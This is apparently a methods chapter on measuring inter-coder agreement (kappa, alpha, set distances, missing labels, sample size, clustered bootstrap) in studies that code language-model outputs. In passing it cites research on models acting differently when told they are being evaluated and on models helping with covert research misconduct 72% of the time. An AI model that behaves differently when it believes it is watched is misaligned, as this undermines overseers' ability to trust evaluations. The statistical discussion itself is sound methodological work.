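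The choice of weights can change kappa considerably on the same table. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, reanalysed 1,734 pairs of human papillomavirus test results, each coded negative, low positive or high positive. Ordinary kappa was 0.68, linear 0.76 and quadratic 0.83. Warrens shows that three-level ordered codes almost always produce this ranking, because most disagreements in practice are between adjacent levels, and concludes that a quadratic kappa needs a stricter standard than an ordinary one. Readers therefore need to know which weights a study used to interpret a kappa of 0.83.

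Warrens also recommends a neglected set of weights, by Domenic Cicchetti, for scales whose lowest level means that something is absent, such as a code with the levels "absent", "implied" and "stated". The distance is 1 between "implied" and "stated", 2 between "absent" and "implied", and 3 between "absent" and "stated". This seems right for a study that mainly reports how often a value appears, because confusing "implied" with "stated" doesn't change that rate.

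### Whether a value appears, and which way it points

A scale from "against" to "for" has no place for a response that never touches on the value. Coding such a response as "neutral" would give it the same code as an ambivalent one. The usual solution is to ask first whether the value or criterion appears at all and, if so, in which direction.

Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, a study of literary judgments. Fourteen language models were shown pairs of passages that retell the same bus journey in a given style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by a language model. Each model chose the passage that better matched the style and explained its choice, once with the correct authorship labels and once with the labels swapped, which produced 5,846 pairs of explanations. Three model coders (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) marked which of six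 criteria each explanation mentioned, and whether it praised (+1), criticised (−1) or was neutral about (0) each passage on that criterion. Two people coded 98 of the pairs of explanations in the same way.

| Criterion | Mention: models | Mention: people | Direction: models | Direction: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a formal rule | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Word choice and sound | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
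| Clarity | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Natural or forced voice | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Novelty | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Fit with the genre | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The mention columns show ordinary kappa, which for the models is averaged over the three pairs of coders. The direction columns show quadratic weighted kappa. Both the models and the people agreed much less on whether a criterion came up than on which passage it favoured.

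But the direction figures make the coding look more reliable than it is. They cover only explanations in which both coders found the criterion, which leaves out the doubtful cases. The two people agreed that 19 explanations mentioned novelty and disagreed about roughly 51 others, so their 0.96 covers about a quarter of the explanations in which either saw it. Direction is also probably easy to guess, because an explanation usually makes clear which passage its writer preferred, and a coder could infer from this how the writer judged that passage's voice or vocabulary.

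Haverals and Martin also compared the majority of the three models with the two people, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a coder misses criteria or adds ones that are not there. F1 ranged from 0.97 for word choice to 0.53 for natural voice. Only 38% of the models' mentions of natural voice matched the human reference, but that reference included the criterion only where both people had marked it. Since the human kappa was 0.34, one person must have marked many explanations that the other did not, and a model that marked them too would be counted as wrong.

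### Several values in one response

A response that gently tells a user her business plan will fail may express both honesty and warmth. If one coder marks both values and the other marks only honesty, they agree about honesty, disagree about warmth, and agree that every other value on the list is absent.

The simplest method is to treat each value as its own yes-or-no code and calculate a separate kappa for each. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. They marked a value +1 if the person asked for it, −1 if the person asked for its opposite and 0 if the mention was mixed or unclear. They then calculated kappa for each value and took a weighted average, which was 0.49 between two people on a 10% sample, 0.55 between a person and a model on the same sample, and 0.51 between the person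 and the model on all 1,500 answers.

The person who coded the full set had seen the model's labels first, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge, and this may have raised that person's agreement with the model. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. An average also hides how much agreement varies between values. A mean of 0.5 could come from values that all score about 0.5, or from some near 0.8 and others near 0.2, and researchers who report a rate for each value need to know which.

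#### Pooling every decision

A second method puts all the yes-or-no decisions into one table, and the researcher calculates a single kappa or alpha from them. With 36 codes and 120 texts, the table holds 4,320 decisions. This method is convenient, but the result is misleading when some values are much more common than others.

Suppose two coders label 1,000 responses without reading them. Each marks "helpfulness" at random in 90% of responses and "devotion" at random in 10%. For either value they agree on 82% of responses, exactly what chance predicts, so both kappas are zero. In the pooled table they still agree on 82% of the 2,000 decisions, but each coder now says "present" half the time, so chance agreement is only 0.50:

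pooled kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

Coders can raise the pooled kappa just by knowing that helpfulness is more common than devotion, even without reading any responses. For coders who label at random at the same rates, the pooled kappa equals the variance of the values' prevalences divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average prevalence. Here that is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. The inflation is smaller when the rates are closer together. With one value at 49% and nine at 10%, random labelling gives a pooled kappa of 0.11.

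*Credibility Matters* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency influencers, pooled decisions in this way for two human coders, 36 themes and 120 interview segments. It reports 82% agreement and an alpha of 0.78, which cannot both describe the same yes-or-no decisions. Expected disagreement on a yes-or-no code is at most about one half, so 18% disagreement allows an alpha of no more than 0.64. Readers can check any such study this way, because alpha cannot exceed twice the raw agreement, minus one, except slightly in very small samples.

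Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, show how to calculate a single figure without the inflation. They calculate observed and chance agreement separately for each value, average each over the values, and then apply the usual formula. For helpfulness and devotion, both averages are 0.82 and the result is zero, as it should be. The figure is a weighted average of the separate Scott's pi values, in which a value with prevalence p has the weight 2p(1 − p). Rare values therefore have little weight, so even this figure can be high when a rare but important value is badly coded.

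In their worked example, three people mark 31 kinds of bias in four news sentences. This is enough to show the calculation but too little to judge the coding. Raw agreement is 0.91, their coefficient is 0.23, and the version based on Gwet's AC1 is 0.90. Twenty of the 31 codes went unused. Without them, raw agreement drops to 0.76 and the AC1 version to 0.65, while their coefficient stays at 0.23. A team that relied on raw agreement or AC1 could therefore raise its agreement figure by adding codes that no coder would use. This matters for a list as long as Anthropic's 339 values, most of which are absent from most conversations.

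#### Distances between sets

The third method compares the whole set of values that each coder marked. The *Jaccard distance* is one minus the fraction of values marked by at least one coder that both coders marked. If one coder marks {honesty, warmth} and the other marks {honesty}, they share one value out of two, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.50.

*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) proposed a measure that also depends on how the sets overlap. MASI multiplies the Jaccard similarity by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has an item the other lacks, and by 0 if they share nothing. In the example, {honesty} is contained in {honesty, warmth}, so the similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the distance is 0.67.

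| First coder | Second coder | Jaccard distance | MASI distance | Share of ten listed values that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honesty, warmth | honesty, warmth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| honesty, warmth | honesty | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| honesty, warmth | honesty, caution | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| honesty | warmth | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| none | honesty | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The last column is the normalised *Hamming distance*, which counts every value that both coders left unmarked as agreement. Adding more values that neither coder marks would shrink it further but leave the Jaccard and MASI distances unchanged. If neither coder marks anything, the Jaccard and MASI formulas divide zero by zero, so the researcher has to set the distance to 0 by convention.

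None of these distances corrects for chance agreement. When Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who labelled at random, the average MASI similarity was 0.35 if each label applied 20% of the time and 0.79 if it applied 80% of the time. To correct for this, a researcher can calculate alpha with one of these distances, as *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) does for recordings that listeners could label with several emotions.

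For example, suppose two coders label four responses. They differ on one, {honesty, warmth} against {honesty}, and agree on the others, {honesty}, {warmth} and {caution}. The average MASI distance between their labels is 0.67 / 4 = 0.17. Drawing two of the eight sets at random gives an average distance of 0.76, so alpha is 1 − 0.17 / 0.76 = 0.78. Alpha would be 0.83 with Jaccard distance, and 0.70 if only identical sets counted as agreement. Because the same labels give different alphas, a team should choose its distance before it sees the results.

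Set distances suit studies that analyse combinations, such as which values tend to occur together. Most values studies publish a rate for each value, and readers cannot tell from a single alpha for whole sets which of those rates to trust. These studies should first report a separate kappa for each value, with the number of responses in which each coder marked it.

### Values named without a fixed list

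In *Values in the Wild*, the coding model made up its own labels. If a second model had done the same, it might have written "truthfulness" where the first wrote "honesty", and a program comparing the labels as text would have recorded a disagreement. Researchers have to decide which labels mean the same thing before they can calculate any agreement coefficient.

Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, automated this step. Their program first combines identical labels, then merges labels whose *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are very close. Next, a language model writes a definition for each label from examples of its use, and the program merges labels again using these definitions. It repeats this with a looser threshold until nothing more can merge.

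The method was tested on 127 messages from an online community, which four people and four versions of a model had coded freely. Merging by label alone hardly changed the measured overlap between coders. Adding definitions raised it by about 5 percentage points over the unmerged labels, and the full procedure raised it by about 8. Three of the four models used for merging gave similar results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro merged more labels and produced overlap about 4 to 6 points higher. The ranking of the coders, especially at the top, was more stable than the overlap figures.

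The final figure therefore depends on the matcher's judgment as well as the coders'. Overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Chen and colleagues gave one coder an unrelated conversation, and its codes still overlapped 15.6% with those of the other coders. When they also told it to produce far too many codes, the overlap rose to 25.2%. The ordinary version of that coder, which had read the right messages, had 39.6% overlap.

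These overlap figures compare the coders' vocabularies. Two coders could both use "honesty" but apply it to entirely different responses, so after matching the labels a researcher still needs to calculate agreement response by response. It would be simpler to turn the free labels into a fixed list and then code again, as Anthropic did in its follow-up. A second coder could use the same list, so the researcher would match labels only once, and readers could inspect the matching.

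### What merging codes gains and loses

Researchers who find low agreement often merge the codes that their coders confuse. Raw agreement cannot fall, because disagreements within the merged group become agreements and no new disagreements arise. Kappa usually rises too, but it can fall because merging also raises chance agreement. One of Warrens's tables compares two classifications of 232 people into three codes: no atopy (a tendency to allergies), atopy without neurodermatitis, and neurodermatitis. The classifications agree 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. Merging the first two codes raises agreement to 95% but lowers kappa to 0.50, because the classifications separated those two codes well and the only distinction left, between neurodermatitis and the rest, is one they made badly.

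In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had two models choose the main value in each of 43,165 Russian texts. The models chose from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which form a circle with compatible values next to each other. They agreed on 14,516 texts, or 34%. Only one of the models could answer "none", which it did for about 19% of the texts. Excluding those texts, the models agreed on 41%.

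The researchers then selected 1,000 texts on which the models agreed, 100 for each value, and had two people label each one. The two people chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.58. They would probably have agreed less on ordinary texts, since the selection favoured clear cases. Both people supported the models' label for only 61% of the texts. At least one did for 95%, but that is a much easier standard to meet.

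Twenty other models labelled the 1,000 texts and matched the reference label 68.3% of the time. They confused some values mainly in one direction. For example, they labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (care for those close to us), but made the reverse error only 2.9% of the time. Two coders with this bias would agree while both undercounting universalism.

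Merging the ten values into Schwartz's four broader groups raised the match to 82.0% and kappa, calculated from the published shares, from about 0.65 to about 0.76. But universalism and benevolence fall into the same group, so researchers using the four groups could not tell whether a model favours humanity at large or the user's own circle. Merging also left 55.5% of the errors in place, because they crossed from one group to another. These errors did not cancel out, and the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation (security, conformity and tradition) by 3.0.

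A distance function can give credit for near misses while keeping all ten codes. Confusions between neighbouring values made up 51% of the models' errors, about twice the share expected from how often each model used each label, so it seems reasonable to set a shorter distance between neighbouring values than between opposite ones. A study would still need to report ordinary kappa as well, because partial credit for choosing benevolence does not support a finding about universalism.

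Merging codes is hardest to defend when researchers keep merging until agreement is high enough. Litkowski, in *Intercoder agreement*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, describes how the OntoNotes project regrouped the senses of a word until coders agreed at least 90% of the time, and warns that this may hide whether the grouped senses belong together. A values study should merge codes only when its research question does not need the distinction between them, and should report agreement before and after merging.

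### Codes built from several other codes

Some variables in a study are computed from the coders' labels rather than assigned directly. Haverals and Martin measured how often a model reversed its judgement on a criterion when the authorship labels changed. A program used the coders' labels to count a "stance reversal" whenever both explanations mentioned the criterion and the two favoured different passages.

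A variable that combines several parts with an "and" rule can be less reliable than any of them, because an error in one part can change the result. Suppose two coders are each right 90% of the time on every part, their errors are independent, and each part truly applies to half of the responses, independently of the other parts.

| Parts joined by "and" | Share coded "yes" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
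|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Raw agreement goes up because the combined code is rarer, but kappa goes down. Kappa would fall less if the parts tended to occur together.

Haverals and Martin reduced the problem by counting a reversal only when at least two of the three coders agreed on the mention and direction in both explanations. They also calculated the rate only among pairs in which the criterion appeared in both explanations. For obeying a formal rule, that left 1,204 pairs, of which 30.1% reversed. The restriction keeps simple absences out of the rate, but it makes the choice of pairs depend on how mentions were coded. For natural voice, about a quarter of the eligible pairs reversed, but the model coders' kappa on mentions was only 0.48, so different coders could have selected a rather different set of pairs.

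The direction kappas of 0.88 and above therefore do not measure agreement on reversals. To measure the reliability of a derived code, a researcher has to build it separately from each coder's labels and compare the results. This needs no new coding. Comparing the coders' reversal rates would also show whether the 30.1% depends on which coder's labels are used.

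## Drawing the shared sample and running both coders

Before calculating any of the coefficients in the previous sections, researchers have to give both coders the same task, decide what to do when a coder returns no usable label, and choose which responses both will code. These decisions can change kappa more than the choice of formula does.

### Giving both coders the same task

Both coders need the same codebook and the same text to code. If one coder's input includes the user's request and the other's contains only the response, they may disagree simply because their inputs differ.

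The information withheld from both coders also matters. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied whether models refuse more requests when told that they are being tested. Before each request they put one of five short texts, including one that announced a formal safety evaluation, but they showed the coders only the request and the response. A coder that knew about the announcement might have expected a refusal and coded a doubtful response as one. A second coder with the same information could have made the same error, and the error would not have shown up in the agreement figure.

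Hints given to both coders raise agreement in the same way. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, tested whether 16 models refuse to help with research misconduct. Some responses from Google's Gemini models were cut short, so in some runs the researchers had these models begin with "Proceeding." or "Not proceeding." They told both coders to rely mainly on this marker if a response was extremely short. This is a sensible way to code truncated responses, but agreement on them shows little more than that both coders can read the marker.

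Neither coder should see the other's labels, which is easy to arrange with models because each label can come from a separate call. It is also best to exclude responses that either coder wrote. The codebook should be final before the shared coding starts. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) gives rules for deciding which layer of an automated software-production system a component or a failure belongs to. Hua froze the rules, then had two fresh instances of one model family apply them to 46 cases that had not been used to write them. The coders' disagreements exposed conflicts in the rules, so Hua revised them and had two more instances code the same cases. Hua rightly doesn't count this second round as a validation, because the revised rules were written to settle disagreements about those cases.

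Researchers should also record and hold constant each coder's exact version, the provider that runs it, its output limit, whether it reasons before answering, and its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Martorell and colleagues compared their primary coder with people on 60 transcripts, once before and once after restricting it to a single provider. One label changed, which moved kappa from 0.73 to 0.77. They can't say whether the provider or remaining randomness caused the change, since a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. A team should therefore save every label, as it may not be able to reproduce them.

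### Missing and invalid labels

A coder sometimes gets cut off before it reaches a decision, or returns a label that isn't in the codebook. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to label financial news as positive or negative, and 2.4% of the labels were invalid, for example "neutral". Two models never returned an invalid label, while one did 6.2% of the time. Megahed and colleagues recommend calculating raw agreement twice, first without the invalid labels and then with each one counted as a disagreement.

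SciIntBench shows how much missing labels can affect measured agreement. It has 270 scenarios, each written in five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, disguised to varying degrees, and the fifth is a harmless request about the same situation. The 16 models studied produced 21,600 responses, and both coders were asked to label all of them. GPT-5.5 returned a valid label for 99.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 for 95.5%. On the 20,548 responses with two valid labels, raw agreement was 96.3% and kappa was 0.94. Counting the remaining responses as disagreements would lower raw agreement to 91.6%.

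| Version of the request | Lacking a valid label from one or both coders | Kappa, both labels valid | Raw agreement, both labels valid | Raw agreement, missing counted as disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 3.1% | 0.88 | 96.3% | 93.3% |
| Overt | 3.1% | 0.94 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| Covert | 5.6% | 0.85 | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Most covert | 7.9% | 0.92 | 96.7% | 89.0% |
| Harmless | 4.6% | 0.82 | 99.0% | 94.5% |

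The last column is a worst case, and the coders would surely have agreed on many of the missing responses. But labels were missing most often for the most covert requests, and the study's main finding is that models fail to refuse these 72% of the time. Kappa for these requests is 0.92 on the valid labels and would be about 0.73 in the worst case if the refusal rate stayed the same. Missing labels don't explain the kappa of 0.85 on covert requests, because it was calculated only from responses that both coders labeled.

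The overall kappa of 0.94 is also slightly too high for a yes-or-no code, because two coders with 96.3% agreement and similar refusal rates could reach at most about 0.93. The figure fits a calculation with four labels, since the coders chose between "compliance" and "refusal" for misconduct requests and between "helpful compliance" and "false refusal" for harmless ones. Their instructions specified which pair to use, so using the right pair took no judgement, but the extra labels lowered chance agreement and raised kappa. With only "refusal" and "not a refusal", the published rates give a kappa of about 0.92. The kappas for the separate versions don't have this problem.

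If a coder's answer is unreadable, a reasonable rule is to resend the same input up to a fixed number of times, then record the label as missing if every attempt fails. Researchers should set this rule before coding starts and report how many labels are missing in each condition. A program should never record an unreadable answer as "not a refusal", because that invents a label, and two coders that both fail on a response would then appear to agree.

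The codebook also needs a rule for broken responses, such as text that repeats one phrase until it hits the length limit. Garg and colleagues let the coder label them "unusable" and left them out of the refusal rates. A response that fails to engage with the request counts as a refusal under PowerBench's codebook. Either rule can work, but they give different refusal rates, so both coders have to follow the same one.

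Labels such as "undetermined" cause a related problem. In Hua's study, each coder assigned three codes to each of 20 software failures. In 30 of the 60 comparisons, both coders said that the information was missing or that no fix was on record, and these count as agreements. The coders agreed in 18 of 20 cases on where the failure began, but in eight of those both said they couldn't tell. Both gave a definite answer in 11 cases and agreed in ten of them. Reporting both 18 of 20 and 10 of 11 lets readers see how much of the agreement concerns the failures themselves.

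### Choosing which responses to double-code

The simplest design is to have both coders label everything, as in SciIntBench. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will produce fallacious arguments on request, came close, with two labels for 23,981 of its 23,990 responses. One of its codes, for responses that supply the fallacy but undercut it with disclaimers, applied to only about 5% of responses. Coding nearly everything twice still gave around 1,200 examples of that code, whereas a random sample of 100 responses would contain about five. Complete double coding also lets researchers repeat every analysis with the second coder's labels. It requires a second full round of coding, which is practical in many studies but less so for one like Anthropic's, with 105 million judgements.

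In a random sample, every response has the same chance of selection, so the sample's rates and coefficients estimate those of the whole collection without adjustment. The sample needs to be large if the code is rare.

A stratified sample divides the responses into groups and draws a set number from each. Garg and colleagues drew 7,200 of their 47,880 responses this way, taking 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests for every combination of four studied models, six languages and five introductory texts. A random sample of that size would have covered the combinations less evenly. The researchers knew each response's group before coding began, and the groups are almost equal in size in the full collection, so the sample needs no correction.

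Martorell and colleagues instead double-coded nearly every power-shifting response in the selected conditions, but only for five of the models they studied. This measures agreement on those five very well, but how far that agreement extends to the other 19 is a matter of judgement.

For a rare code, the sample can be balanced using the primary coder's labels, with as many positive responses as negative ones. This guarantees enough positives, but the resulting kappa applies to an artificial mixture.

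### A half-positive sample: the Moltbook study

Moltbook is a social platform used mainly by AI agents, which are language models that act with little supervision. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, looked for posts that make a "strong identity claim". Such a post refers to AI agents as a group and also does at least two of these three things: claim that agents share a situation, contrast them with others such as humans or AI companies, and state what they are owed or what threatens them. The primary coder, Qwen3.5-397B, found such claims in 78 of the 1,362 posts analysed (5.7%).

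Cha and Kim drew 50 posts that the primary coder had marked as strong claims and 50 that it had not. The second coder, Claude Sonnet, applied the same codebook without seeing the first labels. It skipped three posts, all negatives. It confirmed 19 of the 50 positives and marked none of the 47 remaining negatives as strong claims. Raw agreement was 68% and kappa was 0.37.

Disagreement is far more common in the sample than in the corpus. The coders disagreed on 31 of the 97 sampled posts, all from the positive group, which makes up about half the sample but only 5.7% of the corpus. To correct for this, a researcher weights each sampled post by the number of corpus posts it represents, which is 78 / 50 = 1.56 for a positive and 1,284 / 47 = 27.3 for a negative. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2020) uses the same principle to estimate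 kappa from stratified samples of journal articles.

| | Sample | Corpus, if the second coder adds no positives | Corpus, if it adds 6.4% of the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim, both coders | 19 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong claim, primary coder only | 31 | 48 | 48 |
| Strong claim, second coder only | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Strong claim, neither coder | 47 | 1,284 | 1,202 |
| Raw agreement | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
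| Positive agreement | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

(The corpus counts are rounded, but the coefficients use the unrounded ones.)

Taken at face value, the sample implies a kappa of about 0.54 in the corpus, compared with the published 0.37. This assumes that the second coder would mark none of the other 1,237 negatives, and 47 posts are too few to establish that. As a rule of thumb, when something happens zero times in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 6.4%. (The upper limit of the usual exact 95% interval is 7.5%.) At 6.4%, the second coder would mark 82 more posts across the corpus, and kappa would fall to 0.26. The second coder would also no longer be the stricter of the two, with 112 strong claims against the primary coder's 78.

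If the second coder had marked just one of the 47 negatives as a strong claim, the corpus kappa would have dropped from 0.54 to 0.41, because that post would have represented 27 others like it.

The confirmation rate for the positives is also uncertain, since 19 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 52%. Even if the second coder added no positives, kappa could therefore lie between about 0.40 and 0.67.

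Cha and Kim state clearly that their kappas come from an enriched sample and are not estimates for the corpus. They enriched it because a random sample of 100 would have contained about six strong claims, which is too few. Using many more negatives would have been better. With 300 negatives and still no new positives, the rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 1%, and the corpus kappa would be between 0.47 and 0.54 if the confirmation rate stayed at 38%. Double-coding all 1,362 posts would have been better still. The second coder would have produced about 14 times as many labels, but fewer than the primary coder had already produced.

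Contrasts from such a sample need the same weights. Cha and Kim compared posts about legal and governance events with posts about no particular event, then repeated the comparison on the 100-post sample using each coder's labels. The odds of a strong claim were 5.9 times as high for the legal posts under the primary coder's labels and 3.0 times as high under the second coder's. But disputed posts make up about 40% of the second coder's negatives in the sample (31 posts), compared with under 4% in the corpus. If legal posts are common among the disputed posts, as they are among the primary coder's positives generally, the 3.0 estimate is probably too low.

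The primary coder received each post's event type along with its text. Because the study compares event types, this information could have influenced the comparison, and no sampling design would reveal that influence.

### How many responses are enough

A simple formula for the standard error of kappa uses only figures that a researcher already has:

standard error = √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / number of responses) / (1 − chance agreement)

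About 95% of samples give a kappa within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, provided the responses are independent and the sample is reasonably large. For PowerBench's English responses, raw agreement was 0.948 and chance agreement 0.758. With 100 responses, the standard error would be

√(0.948 × 0.052 / 100) / 0.242 = 0.092

and the margin 1.96 × 0.092 = 0.18. A kappa of 0.78 would then have an interval from about 0.60 to 0.96. With all 2,880 responses the margin is 0.03, and the interval runs from 0.75 to 0.82.

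| Responses in a random sample | Margin at PowerBench's agreement level | Margin at the Moltbook corpus level (kappa 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.18 | ±0.47 |
| 300 | ±0.10 | ±0.27 |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.15 |
| 2,880 | ±0.03 | ±0.09 |

The margins in the last column are more than twice as large, even though the coders' raw agreement is higher (96% against 95%). Strong claims are so rare that chance agreement is 0.92, and dividing by 0.08 (1 − 0.92) instead of 0.24 magnifies every error. A team that bases its sample size on raw agreement alone will therefore choose far too few responses for a rare code.

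The formula treats chance agreement as known exactly. This makes little difference for PowerBench, where the full large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.0169 instead of 0.0172. The simpler formula works poorly for small samples of rare codes. The first entry in the last column is an example, because 0.54 plus 0.47 is more than kappa's maximum of 1.

These sample sizes apply to each group for which a study reports a kappa. PowerBench's kappas for the eight languages differ by at most 0.03, and each has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, so they are weak evidence for ranking the languages. If PowerBench had sampled only 100 responses per language, it could easily have missed even a true difference of 0.15.

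The sample size needed can also depend heavily on the coefficient. Megahed and colleagues planned for five sets of labels and a margin of 0.10, with an allowance for comparing several models. By their method, they needed 216 texts for AC1, 847 for raw agreement and 1,317 for the general version of PABAK. They planned for the largest figure and used 1,350. With only 216 texts, they could not have estimated the other two coefficients as precisely.

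### Responses that share a prompt

The simple formula assumes that disagreements on different responses are independent. This is usually false in studies of language models, because several responses answer the same prompt. For example, if a PowerBench request makes it hard to tell help from a change of goal, the coders may disagree on several of the five studied models' answers to it.

Garg and colleagues showed native speakers the primary coder's labels, and the speakers marked each one right or wrong. The Telugu speaker reviewed 320 labels and disagreed with 68. The 320 responses came from only 16 prompts, and four of those prompts produced 46 of the disagreements. On the other 12 prompts, the speaker rejected 22 of 240 labels, or 9%. A different draw of 16 prompts might have included eight difficult prompts or none.

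Raw agreement is 79%. The margin of error is 4.5 percentage points if the 320 responses are treated as independent, but at least 11 points if the 16 prompts are treated as the units. Adding more models or introductory texts to the same 16 prompts would barely reduce the 11-point margin.

Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, describes the same problem in medicine, where two observers rated 40 swallowing images from 20 patients. Kappa is calculated as usual, as *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* explains, but its standard error must account for the grouping.

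The usual solution is a *clustered bootstrap*, which imitates drawing a new set of prompts. For PowerBench's English responses, a program would draw 576 requests at random with replacement from the original 576, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would keep all five responses and both coders' labels for every request drawn, then calculate kappa. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappas would form the interval. The unit to resample depends on the study. *DeflectBench* resamples the claims its models argued about, and *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* resamples whole conversations.

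Without the individual labels, a reader can still estimate a rough range for the margin of error. If disagreements on the five responses to a request were unrelated, the margin for PowerBench's English kappa would be 0.03, as above. If they always occurred together, the sample would be equivalent to only 576 independent responses, and the margin would be 0.08. The true margin is probably between the two. The range could be much wider for the nationality arrangements, where 40,317 responses come from the same 576 requests. The simple formula gives a margin of less than 0.01 there, which shouldn't be trusted without resampling.

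Resampling prompts covers only the uncertainty about prompts. It treats the five studied models as fixed, so the interval says nothing about a sixth.

### When the coders never disagree

Both methods fail when agreement is perfect. Hua's two coders assigned all 26 software components to the same layers, for a kappa of 1.00. The simple formula then gives a standard error of zero, because 1 − 1 = 0. The bootstrap also gives zero, because every resample contains only agreements.

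Hua instead uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower limit is the lowest true rate of agreement that would still produce this result reasonably often. If the coders truly agreed on 87% of such components, the probability that they would agree on all 26 would be 0.87²⁶, or about 2.5%. Lower rates make the result even less likely, so the 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 1.00.

This interval is for raw agreement. The coders put 15 components in one layer, nine in another and two in a third, so chance agreement was 0.46. If the true agreement were 0.87 and chance agreement stayed the same, kappa would be about 0.76. For the lower limit on raw agreement to reach 0.95, the coders would need to agree on all of about 72 components.

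Even 0.87 is somewhat optimistic, because the interval assumes independent cases. The 26 components came from only two publications, and components from the same publication may be easy or hard to classify for the same reasons.

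## What a given level of agreement shows and does not show

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured a kappa of 0.78, but not whether 0.78 is good enough. Most papers use a verbal scale or a cut-off to decide that, but there is little justification for either.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

The best-known scale for kappa comes from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. It calls a value of up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no evidence for putting a boundary at 0.60 instead of 0.50 or 0.70.

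Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from codes between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs come from a 1969 study of violence on television, whose team, which included Krippendorff, adopted them as a policy for its own results. Krippendorff also holds that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, which a fixed cut-off cannot reflect.

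Papers have since applied these words to different ranges of kappa. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) takes 0.60 as the mark of "strong" agreement and cites a 2012 tutorial by Mary McHugh, whose table labels 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate". Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, put the threshold for "substantial" at 0.80, the top of Landis and Koch's band for that word. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore strong, moderate, substantial or less than substantial, depending on the paper. The choice of scale does not matter for the three evaluator models in the 2025 paper, because their average kappa of 0.118 is low on any scale.

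Strict use of the cut-offs would also rule out a lot of human coding. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no code from each of 14 published political science studies. Using the same codebooks, they each independently labelled 100 texts per code. Their alpha reached 0.667 for three of the 14 codes, and 0.80 for only one of those three. The three coders had not trained or discussed difficult cases, so a practised team would probably have done better, but it is unlikely that all eleven codes below 0.667 are useless.

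Kappa falls as a code gets rarer, so two coders can drop from "substantial" to "slight" agreement without getting any worse at the task.

For a yes-or-no code, a kappa can be turned into something easier to judge. If both coders apply the code about equally often, the share of one coder's "yes" labels that the other rejects is

share rejected = (1 − kappa) × (1 − prevalence)

With a kappa of 0.80, each coder rejects 10% of the other's "yes" labels if the code applies to half the responses, and 19% if it applies to 5%. With a kappa of 0.667, which is Krippendorff's lower limit, the shares are 17% and 32%. The limit therefore allows two coders to dispute nearly a third of each other's examples of a rare value. For PowerBench's English refusals, the formula gives (1 − 0.78) × (1 − 0.14) = 0.19, which matches the positive agreement of 0.81. This share is more useful than calling 0.78 "substantial",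 because researchers can discuss whether their study can tolerate one disputed refusal in five.

### Comparing a coder with itself

The primary coder's agreement with itself on a repeat run over the same outputs is a better benchmark for agreement between the two models than a verbal band such as "substantial". If the primary coder cannot reproduce its own labels, nobody should expect a second model to reproduce them.

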